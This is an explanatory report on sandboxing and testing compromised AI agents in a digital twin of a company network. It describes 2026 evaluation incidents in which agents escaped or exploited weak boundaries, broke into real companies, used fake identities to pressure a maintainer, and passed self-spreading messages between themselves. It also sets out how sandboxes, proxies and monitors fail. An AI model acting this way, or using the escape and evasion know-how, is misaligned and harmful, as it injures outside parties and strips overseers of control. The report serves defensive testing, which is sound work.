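The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes two ways of doing this on his weblog. In one, which he calls an external sandbox, the agent's own software runs outside and sends only its commands into the sandbox. In the other, used by the product Deno Sandbox, programs inside see a placeholder instead of the key. A proxy outside replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only in requests to an approved address. The placeholder method probably suits a twin better, because the agent's software can stay on the same servers as in production. Testers can also see whether a hijacked agent would steal the key, without losing a real one.

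An approved address can still give an agent more access than it needs. Willison notes that the address for Anthropic's models also accepted file uploads, so it could be used to take data out. Some providers offer web search as part of a model request, so an agent with no internet connection could search the web through the provider. The proxy should allow only plain requests for model output, remove options such as web search, and discard any key that the twin supplies. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, makes the more general point that sandboxing determines whether an agent can reach a resource, but a separate control has to determine what the agent may do there.

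Whatever the agents read still goes to the provider. If the copied mailboxes contain real customers' letters, the test sends those letters to another company, possibly hundreds of times.

### Separate runs and a way to stop them

Repeated runs of a scenario must not share anything that an agent can change. According to Redwood Research, agents in the OpenAI incident that were supposed to be isolated from each other noticed one another through a shared package repository. Such contact would also invalidate any statistics that treat the runs as independent, for example if the first run left a note that the next 99 read.

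Giving each run new disks and keys solves most of this. Chainguard, a software security company, says in *This Shit is Hard* that it creates them for each job and destroys them when the job closes. It also writes a failing test for every weakness its security audits find. The example firm could do the same with its inventory, so that a closed path doesn't reopen after an update.

The twin's results need a barrier as well. SC Media argues that the security boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. At the example firm, a ticket agent might read a test report containing a hidden instruction and pass the instruction on as a work order. The instruction could then reach production without any network connection from the twin.

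Finally, the engineers need a stop control that nothing in the twin can disable. They could shut down the virtual machines from the host and, separately, withdraw the model key from the proxy. Without the key the agents can't take another step, but scripts they have already started will keep running until the machines stop. The engineers should test both methods during a run and measure how long each takes.

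The stop control shouldn't depend on the filter that checks the agent's commands. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a few runs, the automatic safety check allowed a malicious program to start, then blocked Claude's attempt to shut it down.

### Anthropic's practices of August 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems from a partner's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It sets out practices for every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and says Anthropic follows them too.

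Tests of hacking ability should by default run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The testers verify this configuration before every evaluation because it may have changed since the last one. If the check took the example firm two minutes before each of 100 runs, it would add three hours and 20 minutes in total, which is little time for a firm that rebuilds the twin for every run.

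Before an evaluation, the testers also have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. It first examines the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and there is no internet access. Ideally, all of this happens inside a second sandbox. For a twin, a healthy copy of the model would be a better choice for this job than the compromised agent, which may not report what it finds.

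Testers must also confirm that the task can be completed. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete the task and are more likely to go outside the permitted scope. Engineers who isolate a twin only by cutting off outside services may therefore encourage the behaviour they are trying to contain. A substitute service that gives a plausible answer is safer than one that never replies.

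Every prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. In the July incidents, the models had been told they had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. An instruction like this may restrain the healthy agents in a twin, but the testers can't rely on it to restrain the compromised one.

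A monitor should follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run. If the agent goes outside the scope of the exercise, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. For its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs. A firm testing a compromised agent would have to adjust this rule, because it wants to see the agent attack the twin's payroll server. The monitor should allow that attack but end the run if the agent tests the twin's outer barrier.

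Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations that ran in its sandbox tools and found no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various configuration mistakes, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic did this review itself, using automated monitors that could have missed something, but the findings suggest that checking the configuration deserves at least as much effort as getting a stronger sandbox.

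### The feed, the data and the fixes

A twin has problems that an ordinary sandbox doesn't, because it takes in data from production and people want to use its results there. *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (Suhail, Jurdak and Hussain, 2022) distinguishes two modes. In replication mode, the twin stays synchronised with the real system and may send updates back. In simulation mode, it runs without a direct connection, so an attacker in the twin can't trigger automatic attacks on the real system, but can still rerun the simulation until they understand how the system behaves.

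A twin frozen at a stated date can run in simulation mode and is the safer choice for most tests with a hostile agent. If the question requires current data, the feed should be physically one-way. A data diode does this with an optical link that has a transmitter on the production side and only a receiver on the twin's side. An ordinary firewall rule is weaker, because most network connections need replies to work, and those replies can carry data. Because the twin can't report through a diode that a file arrived damaged, the sending software numbers the files, adds checksums and sends each file more than once.

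A one-way feed protects production from the twin, but a compromised agent in production can still poison the twin through that feed. An attacker who had hijacked one of the example firm's deployment agents could use its administrator keys to remove a secret account from the nightly export. The twin would then show no route to the payroll server, and the managers would wrongly conclude that payroll was safe. Checking for unusual values may not help, since Suhail and colleagues warn that attackers can keep false readings close to the real ones.

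The firm can reduce this risk by collecting the data with an account that no agent controls and comparing them with an independent record, such as recent logins. It should also keep old exports, because an account that disappears from the list but is still used to log in is suspicious. None of this helps much if the agent was compromised before the first export and could alter every record, so a twin built from production's own records is poor evidence that production is clean.

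To protect the sensitive data in the copy, the engineers should replace customers' names and bank details with invented ones. Each customer should have the same false name in every database. Otherwise records that belong together no longer match, and software that works in production may fail in the twin. Free text is harder to anonymize, because a program that can replace a field labelled "surname" may miss a name in the middle of a complaint.

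Even without personal data, the twin still shows an intruder how the production network is built and, after a test, which attacks worked. The firm should therefore restrict access to the twin and its results as strictly as it restricts administrator access in production. When the tests are over, it has to erase the saved states and backups too, because Suhail and colleagues count badly discarded twins and poorly protected archived ones as targets.

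Fixes found in the twin create a path back to production, which some twins automate. *EdgeAgentX-DT* (Ray, 2025) describes a twin of a military radio network that receives measurements from devices in the field, trains their software on simulated attacks and failures, and returns improved policies to the devices. This loop is useful when the twin is trustworthy, but it would let a hostile agent inside the twin write software for production.

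The example firm should treat a fix from the twin as a suggestion. If a test shows that code agents have too many permissions, an engineer can rewrite the change using production's files and send it through review. Nobody should copy a script or configuration file out of the twin. This needs a new approval step, because the firm's deployment agents normally install changes without one. NVIDIA warns that people who must approve many actions may start approving them without reading them. A few fixes a week is manageable, but asking someone to approve all 150 daily deployment tasks would probably lead to that habit.

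### How much realism to give up

Each barrier makes the copy less complete. Without internet access, a code agent can't look up a new error message, and a mail agent can't reach a supplier's booking page. Tool simulators can fill only some of these gaps. Allowing internet access is also risky. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions involving real people. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that they hadn't broken out of the sandboxes.

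In an open letter from October 2026, the signatories ask organisations to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default. The letter had 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). If a model stays connected, the signatories want organisations to weigh its permissions against how unpredictable its behaviour is. They also want an international body to set containment standards.

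The example firm could apply this in steps, and move to the next one only when a written question requires it:

1. For questions about reach, it could do without the model altogether. A script can use the mail agent's account to try every permitted action in a twin with no outside connection.
2. For questions about spread, the agents have to respond to each other's messages. The firm opens the path to the model's API and nothing else.
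3. If the agents need outside services, the engineers add recorded pages or tool simulators inside the twin.
4. If only a live service will do, they allow that one service, preferably a test account set up with the supplier's agreement, while someone watches.

The firm should be able to answer most of its questions without the fourth step. The list leaves out unrestricted internet access because a firm checking whether its payroll server is exposed has little use for it. Organisations that study what the most capable models do on the open internet have more reason to allow it. Anthropic says that when evaluations of its unreleased models need internet access, it will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope.

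### Whether sandboxing is enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asks whether sandboxes can contain rogue agents that share a channel. In a passage that Willison quotes, he notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. If a message hijacks an agent and that agent passes the message to the next one, the result is a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. Email, workplace chat and shared documents could carry such messages just as the cache did. Each sandbox might work as designed while the attack spreads through messages that the agents are supposed to exchange.

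This is a serious objection to relying on sandboxes in production. At the example firm, mail agents have to pass tickets to ticket agents, so nobody can close that channel without stopping the work. The objection is weaker against the twin's outer wall, because all 60 agents and their messages are inside it, and the testers may want to see a worm spread among them. Green's argument still applies to anything that crosses the wall, such as a cache shared between runs or a report that a production agent reads.

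*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article by Rob Whiteley, chief executive of the software company Coder, blames the OpenAI incident on poor sandbox construction. Whiteley argues that many sandboxes lack access controls and separated privileges common elsewhere in network security, and that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, similarly believes that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped this way, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes.

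If Ptacek is right, the incident is stronger evidence about that sandbox than about sandboxes in general. Even so, a sound sandbox might not hold against stronger models. The proxy in the OpenAI case had flaws that nobody knew about, and careful configuration doesn't remove unknown flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* predicts that robust containment will take years to develop while AI capabilities advance much faster. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), also wants stronger sandboxes, but points out that outsiders can't fully verify the companies' accounts. A company has reason to keep its sandbox design secret, but secrecy leaves fewer people to find the design's flaws.

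The case for sandboxing a twin is strongest where engineers can remove a connection instead of guarding it. If a virtual machine has no network device, for example, an agent inside it can't reach the network by breaking a proxy. The case is least settled for the connection to the model's API, which has to stay open as long as the firm rents its model.

### Grading the barriers

Whiteley recommends a scale that separates removing a resource from guarding it. It comes from the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review. He doesn't name its authors. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4. The examples here apply the scale to a twin's network access:

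| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example in a twin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An open internet connection |
| 1 | A convention that the agent's process can ignore | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software that the process can't bypass from inside, but an operator could reconfigure | A proxy that controls the only exit |
| 3 | The kernel, in a way that can't be undone once applied | A container in a network namespace with no outside link |
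| 4 | The resource doesn't exist inside | A virtual machine with no network device |

The scale is useful because "isolated" can describe anything from 1 to 4. A buyer can ask how strong each layer is and then test it. Whiteley notes that the project provides a program for such tests, but nearly all of the project's scores for 26 products come from documentation.

The taxonomy's pass marks look too low for a hostile agent. It treats data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Whiteley estimates that OpenAI's network boundary, which failed, was a 2. He puts the credentials at 0 or 1, so the environment as a whole would not have passed, but its network layer would have. The example firm should aim for 4 on every path it can remove and treat the model's API, probably a 2, as its weakest point.

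The taxonomy also suggests combining products and taking the highest score for each layer. That makes sense only if the stronger barrier covers every route from the twin to production. A virtual machine without a network device scores 4, but the twin can still affect production if the container inside can write to a disk that production also uses.

Whiteley himself finds two gaps in the scale. It has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or replacement of stolen keys, and it grades whether logs exist but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. If each of the example firm's 60 agents makes a tool request every five seconds, they can make 360 more requests before an automatic stop that takes 30 seconds, or 14,400 if a person needs 20 minutes to respond.

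## How tests in 2026 reached real systems

Between January and July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real companies or tried to deceive real people. The tests were cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack, and none used a twin of a particular firm's network. The agent typically has to capture a "flag", a piece of secret information on another machine in an invented network. Testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the model can do.

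These failures matter for twins because a twin test relies on the same kind of boundary. A twin may be more exposed, since its names, addresses and suppliers come from a real firm.

The rate at which the agents misbehaved is harder to apply to a twin, because the evaluation agents had instructions to attack something and some could work on it for more than a day. The example firm can learn from these cases how boundaries fail, but not how often one of its mail agents would attack an outside party.

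### OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary

In July, OpenAI was running a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The isolation failed at the package proxy described earlier, an internal store of software, which agents used from 8 July to communicate with each other and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

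The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

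OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so only a small minority used the board. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack quickly joined in. The messages probably led some of them to join, though agents that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat.

Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents already had the right flag but expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents obtained their flags, so the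 attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the most detail on the harm. The agents ran commands on 41 workers in Hugging Face's dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also misused a few accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

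Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its package store. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files.

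The alert came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own network. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store.

### The warnings OpenAI had

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The technical report gives their dates:

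| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and around this time an internal team notices both a message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board and a route through the network |
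| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the store crash |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have had administrator control of the store, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after OpenAI has blocked the weaknesses it knows about |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |

From 26 May, agents reached the internet on and off for 54 days before the alert that exposed them. OpenAI had a monitor that reads agents' reasoning (the text a model writes as it works towards its next action) but hadn't applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has refined its monitoring since the incident, knowing what to look for.

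A simpler safeguard would have been a rule that any confirmed breach of a boundary ends the run. The alert on 27 June was correct, and the responders understood roughly what the agents were doing, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. Under such a rule, ExploitGym would have stopped two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

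### Anthropic's tests had no boundary

Anthropic began to search its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The search found three incidents, all in environments from Irregular, an outside evaluator. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out of the test environment to use it.

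That search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic reports that this wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

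| Model | Runs | Effect on real systems | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and data from a company | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |
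| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this run in depth |

The oldest of the first three incidents dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The January case went unnoticed for about seven. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A firm that tests agents therefore can't take a lack of complaints as a sign that its boundary works.

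Either company could have found the open connection before the first run by trying to reach an outside machine from inside the environment, as in the example firm's inventory. Each may have assumed that the other had done this. Anthropic accepts that checking every internet path in advance would have helped, as would watching the logs during the runs. Searching old transcripts is a poor substitute, because the harm has already happened by then and the search can miss cases.

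### A fictional company with a real web address

The four Opus 4.7 runs went wrong partly because Irregular had given its invented target company a name that matched a domain already in use. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one online and misidentified it as the target.

In all four runs the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considered the most serious harm in the first three incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records.

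Looking up every invented name before the test would have revealed the clash. A list of permitted targets might also have helped, since the prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

AISI's tests had a similar problem. Mythos 5 wrongly identified two unconnected software developers as legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and domain records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

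### A model that kept calling the internet a simulation

Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, which probably limited the harm. One company's system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

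Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and hardly reconsidered that conclusion. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognised that the system was real. It showed each tool reply from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise a real system but was much less likely to do so in the middle of its task.

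Anthropic also restarted the model from a point just before it committed to publishing the package, and changed the evidence it saw. With added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. The share of runs in which it went on acting outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In this experiment, the model's statements about whether the target was real were a poor predictor of whether it would keep acting outside the sandbox.

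A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route in every run, although in 22% of the runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. These reruns all started partway through the original transcript, so they show how the model continued a plan it had already begun to form. It might behave differently in a fresh test. An automated grader judged the outcomes.

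Reminders of the permitted scope wore off quickly. The model stopped at once in 90% of the reruns when a reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a single instruction at the start might have had little effect by the end.

Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a transcript after the run. They missed the Mythos 5 case because they wrongly classified everything as simulated, based on the model's reasoning, but they caught the other two incidents that Anthropic had studied closely. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably in Anthropic's own tests. An alarm on network traffic is also useful for a twin that should have no outside connection, because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of where it is.

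### AISI left the boundary open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would show what a capable human attacker could do. As usual in such tests, the developers' filters against hacking were off. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

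Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The comparison is rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

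In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier to stop the agent.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed that data were leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the first unsanctioned actions had taken place three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because the evaluation itself had no monitoring for actions outside its scope.

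Live monitoring could have caught the agents sooner, and a short list of permitted sites could have prevented much of what they did. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A firm could easily make the same mistake by testing newer agents in an old twin without reassessing the risk.

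### Operational failure or model behaviour?

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour fits what their developers intend). The models had been told to capture a flag and given false information about their surroundings. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, took a similarly mild view of OpenAI's agents. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do.

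Good evidence supports the operational reading. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

But the operational reading doesn't explain why models in the same position acted differently. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they realised it was unethical and outside their task. Other agents read the same message board and refused to take part. At AISI, some task prompts wrongly led agents to think no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

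Anthropic has since changed its interpretation. In a later assessment it found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and it now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. In its July report, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured by the internal research model, the newest of the three, which stopped when it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. The original stop may have been luck, so a single reassuring run shouldn't be trusted.

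CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI came to see its incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Training may have been part of the cause. OpenAI found that the main model had become more likely during one training run to probe infrastructure outside its task, and that this behaviour had sometimes earned a reward. Anthropic looked for a similar source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no single cause.

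The two explanations call for different work from someone building a twin. A sound boundary would have prevented the harm in all these cases, whatever the models were inclined to do, and the boundary is the part a firm can fix itself. But if the firm attributes everything an agent does in the twin to a faulty set-up, it may discard the behaviour it wanted to find.

Outsiders have so far been able to check only part of this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and expects this could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

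## Placing a compromised agent in the twin

In the 2026 incidents, nobody had planned for the agents to misbehave. Testers who use a twin have to create the misbehaviour themselves, and their method determines which of the firm's questions the test can answer. They have five main options:

| Method | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted attacker that picks from a fixed list of actions | The agent's accounts, keys and network routes | Actions missing from the list, and any reaction to obstacles | What can the agent reach, and does a known action set off an alarm? |
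| A model told to play a hijacked agent | An opponent that adapts | How a real agent becomes compromised and what it would then do | Do the alarms and responses cope with unexpected moves? |
| The real agent given injected text | The firm's own model, prompt and tools reacting to hostile input | Better-written attacks, stolen keys and flaws in the model | How often does an injection work, and what follows? |
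| A model trained to have the flaw | A fault that survives a memory wipe and new keys | How such a flaw would arise by itself | Does monitoring find the fault, and does the response remove it? |
| A restored snapshot of an agent that was actually compromised | The agent's real memory, instructions and history | Anything nobody saved, such as the attacker's own server | What would have happened next under a different response? |

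### Scripts and role-play

A script takes few resources to run and follows the same rules every time, so differences between runs come mostly from the rest of the twin. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes two ways to produce scripted faults for a group of agents. Testers can alter a correct output from a clean run to match one of 14 known types of failure, or replay failures from earlier trials. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each fault with the response a sound system should give. For example, if an agent crashes halfway through a task, the coordinating software should give the task to another agent. Testers should write down the expected responses before the run, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever happened.

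A model playing a hijacked agent may find a route that no script contains, but it may also refuse to play the role. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 instructions to pass a self-spreading message to other agents. The model deleted the instructions and warned the next agent instead. Recording this as a failure to spread would not show whether the other agents could resist the message, because the model refused to pass it on.

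A model without the usual safety training is less likely to refuse to act unsafely. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a modified version of the Qwen model to write the unsafe behaviour it needed. But such a model may be more or less skilled than the firm's own agents, so its success is weak evidence about what those agents would do.

### Injected text, trained flaws and snapshots

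Feeding injected text to the real agent tests the firm's own model, prompt and tools. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests three places where hostile text can enter a group of agents: input from outside, an agent's profile, and messages between agents. At the example firm, the text could arrive in a letter to a mail agent, a changed system prompt, or a ticket passed between agents.

Testers can use the text to request something harmless and easy to recognise, such as a ticket with an invented reference number. They then don't need to write a working attack to find out whether the agent obeys. The success rate applies only to the texts they tried. An agent that ignores five texts might still obey a sixth written by an attacker.

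A trained flaw is useful because the testers know what the monitoring should find. The example firm rents its model, so it would need the provider's help to retrain it, or would have to train a different, downloadable model. Either way, training may change more than the intended behaviour. Testing is harder still if the flaw stays dormant until a trigger appears.

Snapshots are the most realistic starting point, but a firm can use one only after a real compromise, and only if it saved the agent's memory, prompt, tool descriptions and waiting messages before anyone cleaned up. Anthropic ran a similar test when it reran the July transcripts from partway through.

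Wu and colleagues measured how readily agents continue an unsafe course of action already under way. They built 20 scenarios, gave each agent an invented history in which it had begun something prohibited, and told it to continue. They used a protected record to check whether the agent then carried out a prohibited action. Across four model set-ups, agents did so in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and in 40% to 95% of cases with the unsafe history. The unsafe history also led to rates 5 to 45 percentage points higher than direct requests for the same harmful result.

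This is good evidence that an agent's recent history affects what it does next, so a snapshot has to include that history. But the histories were synthetic, so the percentages may not apply to an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

### Why testing one agent misses spread

Testing agents one at a time can miss harm that they cause together. Suppose the testers send hostile messages to one of the example firm's mail agents, with no other agents running. It opens some odd tickets but has no keys to the servers, so the result looks mild. They then test a deployment agent. It never receives messages from strangers and installs only changes that code agents have marked as ready, so it seems safe too. In the working system, an odd ticket can pass through the ticket and code agents, and the deployment agent then installs the resulting change on all 40 servers.

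An error gains authority each time an agent relays it, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. Two compromised agents can also do things that neither could do alone. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of one agent producing a malicious action while another misleadingly approves it.

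*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under shared rules, or no common authority. Where several organisations share a system, it recommends testing the agents together and including one that has been artificially compromised. Reid and colleagues consider these joint tests essential because tests of single agents can't reliably show whether a compromise would spread.

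An organisation that governs all its agents can run such a test without anyone else's agreement. The framework's advice is to assemble the agents as they will be deployed, start with a few agents and a limited set of actions, and enlarge the test gradually. The example firm appears to govern all its agents, but some of the letters it receives may come from a supplier's agent. The firm would need the supplier's cooperation to include that agent. Without it, the firm can build a plausible substitute, which Reid and colleagues consider less valid.

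The framework includes a strong argument for joint tests but no evidence that they predict real outbreaks. The paper acknowledges that current methods rely on simplified simulations, so what testers evaluate differs widely from what happens in deployment.

### An experiment that measured spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, measured spread in two settings. In the first, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one agent a belief to promote, such as the importance of whales or the supremacy of AI, and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as affected if its memory file clearly promoted the belief when the run ended.

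When the first agent could message everyone, the belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or either of the two Claude models. Few agents adopted the belief in another layout, where the first agent could message only one other agent, which had to pass the belief on to the rest.

In the second setting, a chain, an affected agent exchanged messages with a fresh one, and then the software wiped the conversation so that only the agents' files survived. The messages asked for a specific action, from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. An attempt succeeded if the fresh agent did what the message asked and saved the instruction to pass it on.

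| Agent passing on the message | Succeeded | Sender failed to pass it on | Recipient did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| A later agent that saved the message in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| A later agent that saved it in an ordinary file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Where the agent saved the message mattered a great deal, because the software adds the standing instructions to the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas an agent may never reopen an ordinary file. A firm could use a twin to check whether its agents can edit their own standing instructions, and to measure how much blocking those edits reduces spread.

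Agents with work to do spread the messages less, mainly because the work distracted them from passing them on. A twin with idle agents would therefore exaggerate the danger. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning.

These rates are for unusually effective messages, because the researchers had a language model rewrite the messages over several rounds and kept those that spread best. The results also varied by model, so a firm that uses a different model in its twin can't assume that the spread rate it measures there applies to its real network.

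Evidence from larger networks is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at such spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no sign that any was very successful. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* similarly reports that votes and comments on Moltbook don't affect the agents.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a faster outbreak on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each representing a person. The testers sent one message to one agent. It reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data before forwarding the message. The message circulated for over 12 minutes and used more than 100 model calls, stopping only when the agents reached their action limits. This case shows that such an outbreak is possible, but not how often one would happen. The twin also needs the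 same action limits as production, because lower limits could end an outbreak that would have continued in the real network.

### How a small error reverses the forecast

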